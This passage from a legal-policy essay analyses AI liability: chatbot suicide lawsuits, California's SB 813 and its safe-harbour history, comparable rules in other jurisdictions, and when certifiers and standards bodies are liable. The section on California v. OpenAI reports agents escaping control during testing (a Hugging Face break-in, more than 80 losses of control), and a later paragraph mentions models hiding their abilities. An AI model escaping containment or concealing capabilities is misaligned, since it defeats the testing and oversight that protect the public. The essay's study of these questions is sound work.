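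In May 2025 the court refused to dismiss the main claims about the chatbot's design and warnings, and it wasn't prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The alleged design defects included having no way to confirm users' ages or report problems. National Law Review reports that the court decided the chatbot was a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. A likely explanation, offered by Moody's, is that the court let the claims proceed because they concerned the chatbot's features rather than the ideas it expressed.

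In January 2026, news outlets reported a settlement on undisclosed terms, so the court never decided whether the design was defective. The ruling shows that a missing age check or reporting tool can be part of a claim that survives an early attempt to dismiss it, but it doesn't establish that every chatbot needs an age check. A standard-setter could reasonably include age checks and reporting tools, and an assessor can test both in an afternoon.

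#### Raine v. OpenAI

The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide are suing OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. They accuse the company of rushing safety tests and releasing its GPT-4o model with insufficient safeguards, according to BAM Law's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death and Product Liability Claims Over Teen’s ChatGPT Use*. They also object to a lack of warnings for teenagers and parents, and to features they believe encouraged dependence, such as memory and human-like conversation. The suit combines claims of negligence and strict product liability. The parents argue in part that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains.

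In February 2026 the court coordinated the case with 11 others, and more have joined since. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* shows that the families were still pursuing their claims on December 1. Coordination should make it easier for the families to share experts and evidence, but it doesn't decide whether OpenAI was careless.

If the claim about rushed testing reaches a jury, the dates and results of the tests and the reasons for the release will matter a great deal. The parents could also argue that GPT-5's better answers about suicide and self-harm show that a safer chatbot was possible, while OpenAI could reply that it didn't yet know how to build one when it released GPT-4o. The court would face the same question about timing as in *Fillingane* and *Sappington*.

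#### California v. OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he said the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The safeguards at issue are therefore secure isolation during tests, monitoring and human supervision.

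California is suing OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance rather than negligence, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The unfair competition claim partly concerns allegedly misleading statements about safety. In the nuisance claim, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value, a comparison similar to the one in the Hand formula. California wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, the return of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. No court has ruled on the claims.

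OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In a negligence case, this would be a weak defence by itself, because under *The T.J. Hooper* a company can be negligent even if it follows its industry's usual practice. OpenAI would have a better defence if it could show that no laboratory knew how to isolate such agents reliably, but the state could then ask why OpenAI ran the test at all.

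The complaint also uses OpenAI's disclosures, including its report to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Seeing disclosures used this way may make other companies more reluctant to share similar information voluntarily, though a company that conceals incidents risks a more serious claim later.

In its defence, OpenAI also cites the independent reports on the incident. These are good evidence that the company let outsiders investigate, but METR didn't assess the safeguards or the repairs. To show a court that its testing is now reasonably safe, OpenAI will need an assessment of the new safeguards.

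## Statutory presumptions and defences for assessed developers

A legislature can decide in advance how much an assessment counts in court. The weakest rule lets a jury consider the assessment along with the other evidence, and the strongest stops the injured person from suing. People often call the stronger rules safe harbours.

### Who has to prove what

The table shows how four rules would apply if the chatbot company held a valid pass and a family sued it for negligence.

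| Rule | What the company must show | What the family must show | Effect of a valid pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant evidence | That the assessment bears on the case | Carelessness, as in any negligence case | The jury gives it whatever weight it likes |
| Rebuttable presumption of care | That it held a valid certificate | Evidence of carelessness despite the certificate | The court assumes the company was careful until it sees that evidence |
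| Affirmative defence | That it meets every condition of the defence | That a condition or exception defeats the defence | The company wins even if it was careless |
| Displacement of tort claims | That the law bars this type of claim | That the company broke the approved requirements, if the law leaves that claim open | A judge usually dismisses the case before trial |

A presumption that an assessed developer took reasonable care would add little to its defence against a negligence claim in California. The state has two kinds of presumption. One disappears once the other side produces evidence that could support the opposite finding, and the other requires that side to prove the opposite. A plaintiff suing for negligence already has to produce evidence of carelessness and prove it. The presumption would matter more if it raised the standard of proof, for example to "clear and convincing"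 evidence, or if it cancelled a presumption in the plaintiff's favour, such as the one California applies when a company has broken a safety law. It wouldn't help against a strict product liability claim.

An affirmative defence shifts the trial's focus from whether the company was careless to whether it met the defence's conditions. Carelessness then matters only if a condition or exception refers to it.

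### How SB 813 lost its legal protection

California's SB 813 offered an affirmative defence in March 2025 and became law in September 2026 with only a rule about evidence. (It began as a bill on how long occupational therapists must keep patient records, until Sen. Jerry McNerney replaced the text.)

| Version | Effect in a lawsuit over injury or property damage |
|---|---|
| March 26, 2025 | Affirmative defence if a designated private body had certified the AI, except for intentional misconduct |
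| May 1, 2025 | Rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified AI used reasonable care |
| January 5, 2026 | None |
| July 1, 2026, committee amendment | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| September 9, 2026, signed law | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

#### From a defence to a presumption

The California Senate Judiciary Committee forced the first change. Its analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), called the defence "near total immunity". The defence would have protected anyone who used a certified system, as well as its developer. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system but puts the cars on public roads anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could sue neither the company nor the developer. The committee also pointed out that a family couldn't sue over a certified companion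 chatbot that encouraged a user's suicide.

Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers who act for injured people, argued that courts could already consider whether a company had followed a good standard. It saw no reason for injured people to lose their claims because a company had followed a poor one. Three advocacy groups, including the Children's Advocacy Institute, added that a developer would keep its protection even after the certifier had started to withdraw the certificate.

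McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that covered only the developer and that a family could rebut with admissible evidence. The committee then passed the bill 10–0, which isn't surprising, since a family would have needed such evidence anyway.

#### From a presumption to nothing

The bill then stalled in the California Senate Committee on Appropriations in May 2025. In its analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the committee warned of possible extra costs for the courts. In October the bill's sponsor, Fathom, told Axios that a new version would change the type of legal protection after input from various groups.

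McNerney removed the presumption himself on January 5, 2026. The bill's history on CalMatters lists no reason, so it is unclear whether he was responding to the consumer lawyers, the court costs or something else. TechNet, a technology industry trade group, objected that the new version "lacks clear incentives", according to the Senate Rules Committee's floor analysis that month.

#### From nothing to evidence

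The final clause came from an Assembly committee in July. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists it among several changes that addressed "stakeholder feedback", without naming the stakeholders. Other listed changes gave accountants a bigger role, which suggests that the committee had heard from their profession, but the list doesn't show who asked for the evidence clause.

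Under the signed text on GovBuddy, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. Failing to meet such a standard doesn't create liability by itself. Courts already did much the same. The word "relevant" might help a company persuade a reluctant judge to let the jury hear about an audit, but a judge can still exclude relevant evidence that would mislead jurors. The clause also covers bad results, so a family suing a company could rely on an audit that the company failed.

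When the drafters rewrote the bill in August, they left it unclear which standards the evidence clause covers. The July version created a commission to publish safety standards, and the clause referred to those. The final law drops the commission and requires a state agency to identify existing standards when it writes the criteria for assessors. The clause now refers to a standard "identified" under the law. A court may have to decide whether this includes standards for choosing a good assessor or only standards for testing AI systems.

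BSA, a software trade group, complained about this vagueness. It also feared that voluntary audits would become expected in practice, and warned lawmakers that companies might come to think they needed a state-designated assessor even where other checks suited them better. The fear is reasonable, because if most chatbot companies get audited and one doesn't, a family's lawyer will ask why. But the lawyer would ask that under the ordinary rules on industry custom even if SB 813 had never passed.

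### Protection in other laws

#### Ohio and Texas

Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses an affirmative defence to tort claims that poor security caused a breach of personal data. The business must prove that it had and followed a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's or the ISO 27000 family. The defence does not cover claims for breach of contract. When a framework changes, the business has a year to update its programme.

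Ohio doesn't require an outside assessor, so a business can prepare its own programme and defend it in court later. That keeps the cost down for small firms, but the trial may depend on whether the programme "reasonably conforms", and proving that could take as many expert witnesses as an argument about reasonable care. Data security was also an easier subject, because its frameworks had existed for years before Ohio attached a legal benefit to them.

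Texas's AI law, in force since January 1, 2026, provides a defence for defendants who discover their own violations, for instance through user feedback, attacks by their own testers, or an internal review while they substantially comply with NIST's AI risk framework or a similar one. Following the framework is not enough by itself, though people sometimes describe the defence as a reward for doing so. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, which among other things prohibits developing AI with the aim of encouraging suicide. The defence therefore wouldn't stop a family from suing for ordinary negligence.

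An older Texas law is a better model for a presumption. Since 2003 a manufacturer has had a rebuttable presumption that it isn't liable for a design that met a mandatory federal safety standard, as long as the standard governed the risk that caused the injury. The injured person can defeat the presumption by proving that the standard was inadequate to protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented relevant information. California's 2025 presumption didn't require the standard to govern the particular risk, so the developer of a chatbot certified for data security could arguably have used it in a suicide case.

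#### The European Union

Article 40 of the EU AI Act creates a presumption of conformity. If a high-risk system meets a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company that follows EN 18286 therefore has an advantage if a regulator questions its quality management, but not if the regulator questions the system's accuracy. Regulators can still find that the standard has shortcomings, and can act against a system that presents a risk even though it complies with the Act.

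The presumption in Article 40 concerns a company's duties to regulators. When an injured person claims damages, the article doesn't require a court to presume that the company was careful or that its product wasn't defective.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers damages for defective products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and it counts medically recognised damage to psychological health as injury. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but doesn't have to prove carelessness.

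The directive uses presumptions to help the injured person. A court must presume that a product is defective in three situations:

- The company refuses to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

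Passing a voluntary standard gives the company no matching presumption, but it can use an assessment as evidence that the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect. The company also has a defence if the law required the feature that made the product defective, though that would rarely apply to a chatbot. Unless the member state has removed it, another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. An assessor's records of what tests existed could support this defence.

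#### Medical devices

American medical device law shows when a government check can displace tort claims altogether. A 1976 federal law stops states from imposing safety requirements that differ from, or add to, federal requirements for a device. The Supreme Court has twice decided whether a lawsuit against the manufacturer Medtronic would impose such a requirement.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a part of Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had let Medtronic sell the part because it was substantially equivalent to one already on the market, without deciding whether the design was safe. The court let her claims proceed.

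Charles Riegel sued Medtronic after its balloon catheter burst in his artery. The catheter had premarket approval, which the FDA grants only if it weighs a device's benefits against its risks and finds a reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that federal law barred his claims about the catheter's design, because a jury that upheld them would in effect set a different safety requirement. Patients can still sue if a manufacturer broke the federal requirements and state law gives them a claim for it.

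The *Lohr* court noted that premarket approval took the FDA about 1,200 hours on average, compared with 20 for an equivalence review. A six-week chatbot evaluation by five people working full-time would also take 1,200 hours. Premarket approval differs from AI assessment mainly in that a public agency decides whether the device is safe enough, and the manufacturer can't make changes affecting safety without the agency's permission. No AI assessment in the United States has both features, so there is little case for giving one the same legal effect as premarket approval.

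### Whether legislatures should offer protection

#### The argument for it

The main argument for statutory presumptions and defences is that most assessments are voluntary and cost money, so companies need a reason to buy them. The findings in the 2025 version of SB 813 described legal safeguards as an effective way to encourage responsible development. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* supported SB 813 because the bill could manage risks without heavy regulation, but cautioned lawmakers against deciding too early who should certify companies.

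The Dispatch points out that this incentive depends on the ordinary law being unpredictable, because developers want a shield against liability they can't foresee. If the current lawsuits produce clear rules, a company that easily meets them will have less reason to pay for a certificate, while one that expects to lose in court will have more.

A calculation shows both the attraction and the danger. Suppose the chatbot contributes to a death in half of all years, each death is a $10 million loss, and the company pays for 40% of them, so its expected damages are $2 million a year. Suppose also that a rigorous assessment, including the repairs it leads to, costs $1 million and prevents a quarter of the deaths. If the assessment counts only as evidence, suppose it lowers the share of deaths the company pays for to 35%.

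| Choice | Cost of assessment | Expected damages | Company's total | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assessment | $0 | $2 million | $2 million | 0.5 |
| Rigorous assessment, counts as evidence | $1 million | $1.3 million | $2.3 million | 0.375 |
| Rigorous assessment, complete defence | $1 million | $0 | $1 million | 0.375 |
| Cheap assessment that changes nothing, complete defence | $0.2 million | $0 | $0.2 million | 0.5 |

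If the law provides only an evidence rule, the company saves money by skipping the assessment. A complete defence makes the rigorous assessment worth paying for, and fewer people die. But if a cheap certificate gives the same defence, the company will choose that, and as many people will die as under the evidence rule. Bereaved families receive nothing under either version of the complete defence.

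#### The argument against it

The judiciary committee's objections match the last row of the table. It expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards, as Gujarat's pollution auditors did. A certified developer would also have little reason to look for new dangers or do more than the certificate required. Businesses using a certified system might avoid investigating it, because under the original bill they could lose the defence only through intentional misconduct.

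Supporters can reply that a good law would protect only companies with a good certificate. The state could do much to ensure this by setting the minimum test, choosing the assessor, rechecking some results and cancelling the protection after a material change. But the 2025 bill barred the attorney general from modifying a certifier's plan, and the agency running California's current scheme has until 2028 to work out how to designate assessors. A state should know that its assessors are reliable before it makes families depend on them.

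The loss to families is harder to avoid, because even an excellent assessment can miss a danger, and a complete defence then makes the injured person bear the loss. A legislature could pair the defence with a compensation fund paid for by certified companies. Or it could protect those companies only from punitive damages, so that families could still recover their losses. A 2021 Connecticut law on data breaches gives this protection to businesses with a recognised security programme, unless they were grossly negligent or worse.

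It is also unclear how much legal protection companies need before they will volunteer for assessment. Anthropic supported the final version of SB 813, which offers hardly any, but this is weak evidence because supporting a bill costs much less than paying for an assessment. Connecticut's AI pilot should be a better test, since it also offers companies only evidence to use in private lawsuits. According to Fathom, a University of Connecticut institute will help evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent. If many companies volunteer, legislatures will have less reason to offer a complete defence. If almost none do, the reason may be the price of the assessments rather than too little protection, so the evaluators should ask companies why they didn't take part.

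### Whether liability discourages developers from looking for risks

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argued in 2026 that liability can discourage developers from looking for risks. A company that tests for a danger and finds it can no longer claim that the danger was unforeseeable, and its report may be shown to a jury. The company can avoid creating this evidence by not running the test.

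Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense*, by contrast, advises businesses that use AI to keep records of tests, monitoring, human oversight and model updates, because these can help to show reasonable care. The advice responds to California's AB 316, which stops a company from avoiding responsibility by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (University of San Diego, 2025). The company has to rely on other defences, such as that it couldn't have foreseen the harm or didn't cause it, and good records make those easier to prove.

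Which effect is stronger probably depends on how well known the risk already is. Every chatbot company knows that some users are suicidal. If a company never tests for unsafe replies, its ignorance is evidence of carelessness, because it can be negligent for not finding out what a reasonable company would have. Records help the company only if they show that it tested and acted on the results. For an unfamiliar risk, such as a model learning to hide its abilities, a jury might not blame a company for failing to look. Ramakrishnan's concern is much more serious for unfamiliar risks, which are also the ones that most need investigation.

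A legislature could respond by protecting the search for risks instead of the company's conduct as a whole. For example, it could bar a family from using a test report to prove negligence if the company fixed the problem promptly and told the regulator. The Texas AI law similarly gives its defence to companies that discover their own violations. The protection has to depend on what the company does after it finds a risk, because a protection that covered every internal safety document would let the chatbot company hide the family's best evidence, the April proposal for a counsellor system.

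### The chatbot under each rule

In the invented lawsuit, the company released version 4.3 without a new test, so its pass had lapsed when the user died. A presumption or defence that requires valid certification would not protect it. The result could change if the certifier decided which updates need a new certificate, as California's 2025 bill allowed. A lenient certifier might treat version 4.3's longer memory as a minor change, and the company would keep its protection for an untested version.

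Now suppose the company did have version 4.3 tested in June, and it passed. Managers had still rejected the counsellor system in April.

| Rule | Likely result |
|---|---|
| California's current law | The jury weighs the pass against the April decision, and either side could win |
| California's 2025 presumption | The family introduces the April proposal, and the case continues much as it would under the current law |
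| A presumption like Texas's for product design | The family must prove that the suicide-safety clause was inadequate, or that the company withheld something relevant |
| California's original affirmative defence | The company proves that its certificate was valid on the day of the death and wins, unless the family proves intentional misconduct |
| Displacement, as in *Riegel* | A judge dismisses the case, unless the family shows that the company broke the approved requirements, for example by weakening a filter |
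| The EU's Product Liability Directive | The family needn't prove carelessness, but must still establish a defect and a causal link; the pass is only evidence |

The affirmative defence gives the worst result here, because the company would win on an issue that the assessor didn't examine. The suicide-safety clause didn't cover whether the company should connect users to a counsellor, so a pass is no evidence that rejecting the idea was reasonable.

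A presumption like Texas's handles the gap better. The family could argue that the presumption shouldn't apply, because a clause about crisis lines and lethal doses doesn't govern the danger that builds up over several weeks. If the judge disagreed, the family could still try to prove that the clause was inadequate, but that would be expensive because they would have to challenge the standard itself, with clinicians and statisticians as witnesses.

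For now, California's evidence rule suits the chatbot best, because the pass mark is new, an evaluation of 500 conversations can't rule out rare failures, and no state agency checks whether assessors' conclusions are correct. If a legislature later wants to offer developers more protection, it could start with a presumption limited to the exact version and risk that the assessor tested. That presumption would cover the chatbot's answers about lethal doses, but the company would still have to defend its decision about the counsellor on the merits.

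## When standards bodies and assessors are liable

If the chatbot company goes bankrupt or wins with a statutory defence, the family may look to sue the evaluator that passed the chatbot or the body that published the suicide-safety clause. Neither sold the user anything or had a contract with them. American courts have still let injured people sue in similar situations, though more readily when the defendant inspected or endorsed a product than when it only wrote the standard.

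### The legal basis

Most of these claims rely on section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. It covers anyone who performs a service for one party and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect others. If they do the work carelessly and someone suffers physical harm, they can be liable in any of three situations:

- The carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- They had taken over a duty that their client owed to the injured person.
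- The harm happened because the client or the injured person relied on their work.

Suppose the evaluator loses a batch of failed conversations and reports a pass. Reassured by the result, the company cancels its own tests. A student then dies after an unsafe reply that those tests would have caught. The student's family could argue that the company relied on the evaluator's work.

A second route is negligent misrepresentation under section 311. Someone who carelessly gives false information can be liable for physical harm to a person who reasonably acts on it, or to anyone else whom that action foreseeably endangers. The student never read the report, but the school district did and bought the chatbot because of it.

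Under both sections, the family has to prove carelessness and causation. An evaluator that ran 500 conversations properly and missed a rare failure wouldn't be liable just because the failure later hurt someone.

### Endorsing or testing a product

In 1966 a shopper bought shoes that carried the *Good Housekeeping* seal, and slipped on her kitchen floor the same day. She claimed that the magazine's publisher, Hearst, had tested the shoes carelessly or not at all. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), the California Court of Appeal let her sue for negligent misrepresentation because Hearst had endorsed the shoes for its own profit and the seal implied that an independent expert had examined them.

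Hearst argued that calling the shoes "good ones" was only an opinion. The court replied that a company claiming superior knowledge can be liable for careless opinions too. The court also held that Hearst's promise to refund or replace defective products didn't limit its liability for injuries.

The court did protect Hearst from strict liability. The seal implied only that Hearst had examined samples, so Hearst shouldn't have to pay for every faulty pair however careful it had been. The ruling also came before any trial, and a jury could still have decided that new shoes are normally slippery. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the same court refused to extend *Hanberry* to a magazine that had only carried an advertisement.

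Underwriters Laboratories faced a similar claim over a fire extinguisher that exploded in Virginia in 1963 and injured an apartment worker. The label included the laboratory's name and the word "Inspected". The laboratory said it didn't approve designs, but the judge in *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation* (1967) thought listing a product amounted to approving its design. The local fire code let officials rely on such listings, so the listing had helped sell the extinguisher.

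The judge found no earlier decision on a testing company's liability, so he applied section 324A and sent the case to trial. He didn't find that the laboratory had been careless. The laboratory blamed the manufacturer for joining the metal parts badly, which would have been a fault in production rather than in the approved design.

In *Hempstead*, the judge compared the risk after a careless approval with the risk after a careful one, which helps injured people. In *Patentas v. United States* (1982), a federal appeals court read section 324A more narrowly and asked whether the inspection had made things worse than they already were. A careless chatbot evaluation might increase the risk under the first reading but not the second, unless someone had relied on it.

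### Writing the standard

Two courts reached opposite conclusions about the American Association of Blood Banks, which wrote standards for blood banks and accredited them. William Snyder caught HIV from a transfusion during heart surgery in August 1984, seven months before regulators approved a direct blood test. The association hadn't recommended a substitute that some blood banks were already using, a test for past hepatitis B infection, which was common among people at high risk of AIDS.

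In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld a jury's verdict that the association was negligent and 30% responsible. Its share of the damages was $405,000. The local blood bank's director had called the association's standards "basically the Bible", and the state accepted the association's inspection reports in place of its own. A doctor who spoke for the association had written privately in January 1983 that the most it could do was "buy time".

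In *N.N.V. v. American Assn. of Blood Banks* (1999), the California Court of Appeal rejected a claim on behalf of a child infected during heart surgery in December 1984. The family said the association should have recommended the hepatitis test, direct questions to donors about their risk, and donations from relatives and friends.

| Question | *Snyder* | *N.N.V.* |
|---|---|---|
| What did the association need to foresee? | That transfusions could spread AIDS | That the missing measures would make transfusions safer |
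| Would a recommendation have changed anything? | The blood bank's managers said they would have followed it | The family had no evidence that it would have excluded the infected donor |
| How did the court see the association? | As the governing body of an industry with money at stake | As a forum for scientific debate that had taken the majority's side |
| What would liability do? | Make the association take patients' safety more seriously | Discourage experts from writing or revising standards |
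| How did the case end? | With a jury's verdict | With a judge's ruling before trial |

The courts differed mainly over how to judge a body that makes a decision while experts are still arguing. The evidence on causation also explains some of the difference, but better medical knowledge can't, because the child's transfusion took place four months after Snyder's. The California court noted that a San Francisco study had found no useful link between hepatitis results and AIDS rates. Opponents of the test also feared that it would attract infected donors who wanted to know their status.

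The California court asked the better question about foreseeability, because a standards body is at fault for omitting a measure only if it had good reason to think the measure would help. But the New Jersey court was right to be suspicious of an association whose members would have had to pay for the test. If chatbot companies wrote the suicide-safety clause, and their emails showed that they left out long conversations to save money, a court should defer to them much less than to independent clinicians who made an honest mistake.

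The California court also distinguished writing standards from inspecting. It contrasted the case with a 1994 case in which a plumbing association had kept a manufacturer's pipes on its approved list after finding them defective. The court in that earlier case held that the association could be liable, and wasn't persuaded that liability would drive it out of certification. The partial dissent in *N.N.V. v. American Ass'n of Blood Banks* would have applied section 324A to standard-setting as well, unless public policy justified an exception.

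Some AI assessors, including those in Connecticut's pilot, will do both jobs. They would find it harder to argue in their defense that they were only taking part in a scientific debate.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, was PIP's notified body under EU law. TÜV approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times, according to a judgment of the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court. In March 2004, TÜV also certified the implant's design after examining a file PIP had submitted.

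A criminal investigation established that PIP had begun using the unapproved industrial gel in October 2002. In 2004 it bought none of the approved gel but made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the previous three years combined. PIP removed its purchases of industrial gel from its computer records but didn't falsify the figures for the approved gel. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department several times between 2004 and 2009 and missed the discrepancy.

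TÜV, the certifier, also told PIP when its inspectors were coming, and PIP staff hid the unapproved gel before each visit. TÜV took no implants from the production line for analysis. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation the same month, so women with PIP implants had good reason to pursue claims against TÜV.

#### The Schmitt ruling

Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany, sued TÜV for €40,000. The German courts asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, what a notified body had to do. In its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take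 all the steps needed to fulfil its obligations.

The court agreed that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left each country to decide when a patient could claim damages. German courts had so far rejected such claims and a French court had accepted them, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*.

#### The French judgments

The French litigation has lasted well over a decade. The table combines announcements from the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) and the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) with reports in Le Quotidien du Médecin, DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) and Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos*.

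| Date | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV is liable |
| July 2015 | Aix appeal court | TÜV is not liable |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | Overturns the 2015 ruling and sends the case to Paris |
| February 2021 | Aix appeal court, in a second case | TÜV is liable and must pay €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women, as an advance |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | TÜV is liable, but only for September 2006 to April 2010 |
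| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | TÜV was careless, but the Lyon appeal court must reconsider compensation |
| January 2026 | Toulon commercial court | Final awards of €6,000 to €47,000 for 371 women |

In 2023 the Cour de cassation accepted that the missing gel purchases were an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. A call to the gel's only authorised supplier would also have exposed the fraud. But the Cour de cassation found it contradictory that the Aix court had held TÜV responsible for implants from April 2001 onwards, before the fraud began and more than three years before the November 2004 audit that should have revealed it.

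In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland replies that its job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants. It adds that PIP systematically deceived it and that the criminal courts recognised it as a victim. That is true, but TÜV could still have been careless. PIP hid the industrial gel well, but TÜV's auditors could have detected it by comparing two numbers.

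### The Jensen Farms audit

In July 2011 an auditor gave Jensen Farms, a cantaloupe grower in Colorado, a score of 96 out of 100 and a "superior" rating. The farm had hired Primus Labs, which subcontracted the audit to the auditor's firm. About a week later people began falling ill with listeria. The outbreak was traced to the farm's melons and killed at least 33 people.

Federal inspectors found pools of water on the packing-house floor and equipment that was hard to clean. The farm had also stopped putting disinfectant in its wash water. The auditor had recorded this and still awarded the high score. Congressional investigators criticised the audit for not holding the farm to the FDA's recommendations.

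Victims and their families sued Primus Labs and the farm, which went bankrupt. The litigation mostly settled, so it produced no leading ruling on what a food auditor owes to the people who eat the food.

A high total score can hide a dangerous failure. A chatbot could score 96 out of 100 for its crisis line, tone and response time while telling a few users what dose would be lethal. The suicide-safety clause avoids this by failing any chatbot that does so even once.

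### Terms for an AI assessment

An assessor can reduce its legal risk and do better work by changing a few terms of the engagement.

The scope of the evaluation needs to be clear wherever the result appears, including on a badge. Hearst let manufacturers attach its seal to products, where shoppers saw the endorsement but not the testing behind it. If the chatbot company puts "independently certified" on its home page, parents may think the evaluator tested everything. The contract should require the badge to name the version and the risk that were tested, and should let the evaluator withdraw the badge.

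The evaluator should also be able to make unannounced checks. EU law now requires notified bodies to visit each medical device manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years. For the chatbot, the evaluator can do some of this checking cheaply by sending messages from ordinary accounts. An unannounced visit to the complaints team would cover the rest, because staff couldn't tidy the log first.

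An evaluator can easily find some warning signs by comparing records from different departments, as TÜV should have done. Suppose the chatbot company's log shows that clinicians graded 900 complaints in March, but payroll shows they worked only 30 hours. That is two minutes per complaint, too little time to read a forty-message conversation. The evaluator should then ask for the clinicians' notes and regrade a sample.

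The contract should give the evaluator the power to suspend its finding, and confidentiality terms mustn't stop it from warning a regulator about a serious danger. An evaluator that finds a defect and leaves its certificate in place would be in much the same position as the plumbing association.

#### What a disclaimer can do

A limit on liability in the evaluator's contract binds the company that signed the contract, but usually not a user who never saw it. *Hanberry* suggests that wording on the certificate won't necessarily protect the evaluator either. A disclaimer such as "We accept no responsibility for any use of this report" is therefore weak protection against a claim by a bereaved family.

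An accurate statement of what the evaluator didn't test is more useful. If the evaluator states on the report's first page that it tested only English, a district that bought the chatbot for Spanish-speaking students could hardly claim to have reasonably relied on the report. But the statement won't excuse careless work within the stated scope.

The evaluator could also ask the company to promise to cover any claims made against the evaluator. That promise is worth little if the company collapses, as PIP and Jensen Farms did.

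#### Insurance for the assessor

Suppose the evaluator charges $300,000 a year, and a court holds it 30% responsible for a $10 million loss, the same share as in *Snyder*. It would owe $3 million, or ten years' fees from that client. If this happened after one engagement in 100, the average cost would be $30,000 per engagement. Raising the fee by a tenth would cover that, but the evaluator would have to charge more to cover legal costs and the insurer's margin.

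A small nonprofit couldn't safely bear a $3 million loss, so a buyer should ask for proof of insurance. The policy has to cover AI, which some insurers now exclude. It also has to stay in force long after the work is done, because many professional policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force. The Toulon court was still deciding awards in 2026 over audits that began in the 1990s.

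Insurance works much less well for catastrophic risks. If a model caused $10 billion of damage, an evaluator held liable for even 1% of it would owe $100 million, more than most evaluators could pay or insure against. The threat of a larger judgment wouldn't make such an evaluator more careful, because it can't lose more than it has.

### Protecting assessors who act in good faith

Liability can improve assessments by exposing lenient assessors to damages. An evaluator that fears losing a client also has to consider what a jury would think of its report. The Gujarat experiment suggests that assessors need some pressure against leniency, although it didn't test the effect of lawsuits.

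The same threat can drive good assessors away or make their reports less useful. An evaluator might refuse to examine the riskiest models, narrow its scope until a pass means little, or fill its report with vague warnings. The California court worried that standards bodies would also hesitate to replace an accepted standard, because doing so could look like admitting the old one was wrong.

Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing. Auditors would have to follow established best practices to qualify, and the protection would have to avoid a "liability gap".

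A safe harbour protecting evaluators from lawsuits by developers is easy to justify, because it encourages critical reports without limiting injured people's claims. A company shouldn't be able to sue an evaluator for honestly reporting a failure or for testing the company's safeguards through ordinary accounts.

Protecting standards bodies and assessors from lawsuits by injured people is much harder to defend. The dissenting judge in *Snyder* would have made the blood-bank association liable only if it had failed to act in good faith. The majority replied that no statute had created the association and that it did not answer to the public or the government. The same objection applies to a private AI evaluator. Under a good-faith rule, TÜV could have escaped liability for careless audits unless someone could show that it had acted dishonestly.

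The gap would be worst if a legislature protected the developer as well. The family would then get nothing even if both the developer and the evaluator had been careless, because the developer could rely on its certificate and the evaluator on its good faith.

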